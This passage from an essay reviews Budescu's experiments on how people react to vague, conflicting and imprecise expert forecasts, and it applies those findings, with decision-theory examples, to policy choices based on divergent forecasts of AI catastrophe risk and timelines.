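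Benjamin and Budescu's suggestion that people may find narrower forecasts more credible does not fit these numbers. In every set whose average lay towards the high end, the narrower forecast was the higher one, so extra trust in it would have raised the estimates. Their other suggestion, that people distrust the most threatening forecasts or think extreme rises unlikely, fits better. Respondents also guessed about 1.5 inches lower when the experts disagreed than when they shared a range, so they seem to have settled the disagreement partly in favour of the milder forecast.

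Benjamin and Budescu conclude that experts seem to agree only when their forecasts intersect and are balanced. People's ratings of the forecasts support the claim about intersection. The claim about balance has less support, because asymmetry changed people's estimates but did not significantly affect their ratings.

The effect on confidence shrank in Study 2, where mean confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.39 for the shared range and 4.23 for both the conflicting points and the mixed sets. The insurance effect was no longer significant (p = 0.46). Respondents now chose from four fixed levels of cover instead of bidding, and only one in ten could receive a payment based on performance. The change of method may have hidden a real effect, but with so many respondents, the study would probably have detected a large one. Most of the evidence for conflict aversion in these experiments comes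 from the final ratings, where people saw the sets side by side. Dan and colleagues also showed people the sets side by side when they found strong aversion.

People's ranges were too narrow even by their own account. Respondents also gave a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Under the shared range, these 90% ranges averaged 17.5 inches wide. If every value from 10 to 40 is equally likely, a 90% range has to be 27 inches wide.

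### As precise as the subject allows

In 1995, Budescu and Thomas Wallsten had proposed another reason for preferring "10 to 40" to a pair of exact figures. According to their *congruence principle*, people want a forecast to be as precise as its subject allows. They expect an exact figure for the chance that an American man will reach a certain age, because statisticians can calculate it from good records, but they would doubt an equally exact figure for the chance of a large fall in unemployment.

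Investors' preference for slightly imprecise earnings forecasts fits this principle. Du and colleagues also analysed 11 years of forecasts by company managers and found that firms with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give ranges. Managers thus seem to follow a similar rule to investors when deciding how precise to make their forecasts.

The insurers' answers support the same conclusion. For house fires, where companies have plenty of claims data, 15% of insurers found it unusual that both firms said exactly 1%, while 48% found it unusual that both gave the same range. For hurricanes, 52% found the shared exact estimate unusual and 32% found the shared range unusual. The hurricane difference was not statistically significant, but a general preference for exact estimates would not explain the reversal.

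The sea-level results may reflect congruence as well as disagreement. People may have disliked the conflicting forecasts because the experts disagreed, or because each expert gave an exact figure for something 50 years away. A clean test of these explanations would need a pair of experts who both say exactly 25 inches, and neither study included one. The mixed sets in Study 2 help to separate them. Experts with separate ranges gave no exact figures, yet people rated them much like experts who gave conflicting exact figures, so disagreement itself seems to matter.

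### Policymakers at the Paris conference

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, including Budescu, interviewed policymakers rather than students or online panels. They spoke to 217 of them at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The policymakers first gave probabilities for four levels of warming by 2100 (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C), assuming that countries kept their pledges. The researchers then showed them a path of future emissions and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again. Few people's probabilities added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them.

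About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change their answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured how far apart two sets of probabilities were on a scale where 0 means identical. The policymakers' first answers were an average of 0.41 from the forecast. Their new answers were 0.32 from the forecast and only 0.21 from their first answers.

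The team repeated the experiment with European MBA students who were preparing to play delegates in a simulated negotiation. Their initial beliefs were similar, but they moved closer to the models, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly. The main text reports 140 students, but the methods section and participant table list 113, which fits the size of the main comparison.

Everyone saw a box covering the central 90% of the models' predictions. Some saw only the box, some also saw a dot for each model outside it, and some saw a dot for each of the 30 models. Policymakers who saw all 30 dots were more likely to move towards the forecast. They did not find this version less credible, although it clearly showed the disagreement between models. Perhaps 30 dots clustered around a common centre look more like agreement than two experts' estimates of 10 and 40 do.

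Showing policymakers every model had a significant advantage when the researchers checked each level of warming separately for movement towards the forecast, but not on their other measures, such as the overall distance. The students showed no such benefit, though the difference between the two groups was significant at the usual 5% level in only one of four analyses. The experiment is a reason to test the format again, but only weak evidence that policymakers need different charts from students.

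*Nature Climate Change* published a corrigendum on 5 April 2017. The journal's change history for the paper by Bosetti and colleagues lists only a correction to author names in two references, dated 2 March.

Bosetti and colleagues give three possible reasons why policymakers stayed so close to their earlier beliefs. One is that policymakers were more confident in their first answers than students were. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, those with more confidence ended up further from the forecast. But confidence made no such difference among negotiators, and its effect was not significant in most analyses of the unrescaled answers.

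Another possibility is that negotiators did not want to depart from their country's official position, even in a survey. They did end up further from the forecast than the other policymakers, as we would expect if this were true.

Policymakers may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers asked, which was how warm the world would get if emissions followed the path shown. Someone who doubted that path might have answered with how warm they actually expected the world to get. Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for most people to adopt the models' forecast, but that holds only if they take the path as given. A policymaker who expected higher emissions could trust the models completely and still have good reason to give a different answer.

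## What does this imply for decisions based on forecasts about advanced AI?

In the sea-level and Paris studies, people heard forecasts and reported what they believed. Governments also have to act on forecasts, sometimes under *deep uncertainty*, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that produces them. Advanced AI is an example, but applying Budescu's experiments to AI is an inference, and the situations differ in important ways.

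### Paying for safety

Budescu's closest work to this kind of decision is a set of 2014 experiments on losses, run with colleagues including Robert Lempert, who develops planning methods at the research organisation RAND, and the climate researcher Klaus Keller. Participants knew only part of an urn's contents and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on a draw from it. They preferred safe actions even at a high premium, and this preference grew stronger as the range of possible probabilities widened.

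The researchers compared these choices with the predictions of several decision rules. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the least bad worst possible result, fitted well. So did a rule that infers a single probability from the partial information and then maximises expected value, especially when the range was narrow.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose, for example, that a loss of 100 has a probability between 2% and 30%, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 20.

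- Someone who applies maximin to expected losses compares 30, the worst case without the precaution, with 20, and buys it.
- Someone who uses the midpoint of 16% compares 16 with 20, and does not.

The first person will pay up to 30 and the second up to 16. The gap of 14 is half the width of the range multiplied by the loss, so under maximin the premium grows with vagueness, as it did in the experiments. When the range is narrow, the two rules lead to nearly the same choices. The success of expected value at narrow ranges is therefore less informative, because it could fit the choices of people who were really following maximin.

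A range does not by itself favour the precaution. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing when the probability is a range. One optimistic rule chooses the option with the best possible expected result. Here that is going without the precaution, with an expected loss of 2. Another rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. It permits both options here, because the precaution is worth buying above 20% but not below, and the range includes both.

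Budescu and colleagues also gave some participants one of two decision aids. One asked people for their own probability distributions and calculated the expected value of each action. The other graphed the expected values over the whole range of plausible probabilities. For the example above, the graph would show the expected loss rising from 2 to 30 and exceeding the cost of the precaution at probabilities above 20%. Each aid reduced vagueness avoidance, and expected value described people's choices better when they had an aid.

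### How far apart the AI forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

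The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds forecasts of a similar event that four leading AI models made that September. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
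| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the experts' figures with an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That number comes from press coverage, not from a survey question with a defined event and date, so some of the gap may exist because he and the experts were answering different questions.

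Forecasts of timing also span decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

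These experts gave exact probabilities for an uncertain date, so this is not vagueness in Budescu's sense. The catastrophe forecasts are also exact numbers, which differ from one forecaster to the next. In his terms, the public debate about AI risk looks more like conflicting point estimates than a range everybody agrees on.

The first panel report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Smithson's formulas gave the same even split for the adjoining sea-level forecasts of 10–25 and 25–40 inches, and people rated those forecasts much like outright conflict. People may therefore interpret the similar mixture in AI forecasts mainly as disagreement, but this is a guess from one experiment on another subject.

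LEAP's first wave doesn't supply the probabilities needed to weight and combine the slow and rapid rows of the table. Its figure for rapid progress seemed to be a probability, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that it was the share of panelists that respondents expected to choose that scenario later. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 30% chance that the whole panel will. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

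### An expert's range has no guaranteed limits

In the urn example, the known balls rule out any probability above 30%, but no comparable fact limits a forecast about AI. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

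Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same error more widely. Superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is, so this does not show that the catastrophe forecasts are too low. But experts put the risk by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, so faster progress than they expected is a reason to move towards 5%.

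Without guaranteed limits, a person who follows maximin has to decide whose estimates count. Suppose, as a simplification, that 2%, 6% and 25% are rival estimates of the probability of losing 100, and that a precaution costing 10 would remove the risk. The person would take the precaution if the 25% estimate counts, but not if only the other two do. Adding one high estimate can therefore reverse the decision, however many forecasters give lower ones.

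The graphical decision aid suggests a better use of such numbers. A precaution is worth buying, on average, when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. At a cost of 10, the threshold is 10%, and the three estimates fall on both sides of it. At a cost of 1, the threshold is 1% and all three estimates lie above it, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Widely different forecasts can therefore justify the same cheap precaution, provided that it works.

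### Restraint has vague costs too

Participants in the 2014 experiments could buy safety at a known price. The loss from slowing AI down is not known, because the benefits it may delay are themselves uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median predictions for US life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

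The choice between restraint and speed is therefore closer to Kramer and Budescu's vague-vague pairs than to a choice with a safe option. In the earlier example of a loss of 100 with a probability of 2% to 30%, someone who follows maximin takes a precaution that costs exactly 20, because the worst expected loss without it is 30. If the precaution instead costs between 8 and 32, the midpoint is still 20, but the worst case with the precaution is now 32, so the same person goes without it.

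It is hard to predict which option a person who avoids vagueness would choose. Kramer and Budescu's students mostly chose the narrower range, but they could see how wide each range was. People comparing AI policies have to judge the widths themselves. One person may regard slower progress as the familiar and more predictable course, while another may focus on the lives lost to delay. Framing makes prediction harder still, because those lives can be seen as a gain from speed or a loss from restraint, and people often react differently to vague gains and vague losses.

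The forecasts for slow and rapid progress are also not estimates of what a policy would do. A world in which progress is slow because research proved difficult may differ from one in which governments slowed it by law. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect AI models' forecasts under particular policy scenarios. These are more directly relevant to the decision, but the institute calls them preliminary.

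### Camps instead of anonymous experts

Benjamin and Budescu gave their two sea-level experts no names or history, but listeners in the AI debate often know who is speaking. Amodei, for example, leads a company that builds the technology he warns about, which one person may take as a sign of inside knowledge and another as a reason for suspicion.

This could change how people react to conflict. Smithson suggested that people dislike conflicting sources partly because they have to disagree with at least one of them. That doesn't much bother somebody who rejected one camp long ago, and who may not average the forecasts or lose confidence at all. The policymakers in Paris, who stayed close to their earlier beliefs, may be a better guide to how such people react than students who saw two strangers' forecasts on a screen.

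Debate has done little to reduce disagreement about AI risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. It later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. Large differences over AI remained both times.

We also can't tell whom to believe from how accurate the forecasters have been so far. In results from September 2025, which covered 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Even if one group had clearly done better on those questions, it might not have been better at judging the risk of a catastrophe decades away.

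### Is avoiding vagueness a mistake?

Advisers should help policymakers overcome vagueness avoidance if it is a mistake, but not if it is reasonable caution. Philosophers and economists disagree about which it is, and Budescu's experiments cannot settle the question because they measure what people do rather than what they should do.

Ellsberg's unknown urn provides a simple argument that it is a mistake. Under the rule he proposed, a cautious person could treat the urn as if 37.5 of its 100 balls were winners, whichever colour wins. If that person otherwise cares only about average winnings, they would value a bet that pays $100 on red at $37.50, and so would sell it for $40. They would do the same with a bet that pays $100 on black. But if both bets are on the same draw, one of them must win, so the person has sold a certain $100 for $80.

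A defender can reply that a sensible person would notice this and refuse to sell both bets, because the pair is not vague even though each bet is. This reply works, but the defender must then give up the idea that each bet has a fixed value regardless of what else the person holds.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends a related kind of flexibility. He agrees with the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. But he argues that a rational person aims for robustness, meaning choices that hold up across the plausible probabilities, rather than avoiding vagueness for its own sake. Robust choices depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Nehring thinks vagueness avoidance is at best "semi-rational" if one insists on those conditions.

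Some philosophers defend ranges as descriptions of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, who doubted that the strength of an expectation could be put on "any numerical standard". Whether to use ranges in decisions is a separate question. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the main practical reason for doing so, which is that avoiding vagueness is sometimes desirable. If the challenge succeeds, a range could still be the honest way to describe weak evidence about AI without being a reason for extra caution.

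The two sides disagree about whether vague probabilities justify more caution than the size of the possible loss already does. The stakes of AI seem to strengthen the case for extra caution, because an insurer's errors can average out over thousands of policies, whereas a global catastrophe would happen only once. However, an expected-value calculation can already count an irreversible loss as enormous.

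The decision aids may have made people avoid vagueness less by correcting a mistake. But both aids displayed expected values, so they may instead have drawn attention to averages and away from a worst case that people had good reason to fear. The graph's effect is some evidence for the first explanation, because the graph reduced avoidance even though it also showed the worst case.

Lempert's own method, Robust Decision Making, avoids choosing a single probability. Planners instead use computer models to examine how plans would perform across many possible futures (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines an accompanying norm, *robust satisficing*, which favours a plan that does well enough in a wide range of futures over one that does best in the expected future. This approach suits an AI policy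 that governments can revise as evidence arrives. But planners still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and the AI camps disagree about that.

### Should forecasters give ranges or exact numbers?

Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle suggests that people would find a range for AI risk more credible than an exact figure such as 5%. The best evidence for using exact numbers comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the forecasts to match common verbal expressions of likelihood, including those that intelligence analysts are advised to use, consistently made them less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular way of scoring.

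For rare catastrophes, the loss of detail may matter more than an accuracy score suggests. Many tournaments score forecasts by squared error. If a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is 5%, the error adds (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the expected penalty. Saying 70% when the true probability is 60% adds 0.01. Yet with a loss of 100, the first error cuts the justified spending on a precaution by 80%, from 5 to 1, while the second raises it by only about 17%, from 60 to 70. A phrase such as "very unlikely" could cover nearly every figure in the table of AI forecasts above, even though those figures would justify very different policies.

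That argument assumes that forecasters can tell 1% from 5%. Geopolitical forecasters demonstrated their skill on questions whose outcomes became known, so Friedman and colleagues could score them. Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the extra precision in those forecasts may carry no information.

Coarsening a forecast by replacing 62% with "likely" throws information away, whereas "62%, and probably between 50% and 75%" keeps the number and adds a range. The 2018 results therefore count against vague words much more than against ranges that accompany a best estimate. Forecasters who give only a range are hard to hold accountable, because "0% to 100%" can never be wrong. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, point out that the theory for evaluating exact forecasts is well developed, while a comparable theory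 for ranges was lacking. They extend the standard tools to ranges, but in a form that depends on the decision the forecast will be used for.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether exact numbers make decision makers overconfident. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. In AI forecasting, exact numbers may therefore pose a greater risk of overconfidence for the people who produce them than for those who read them.
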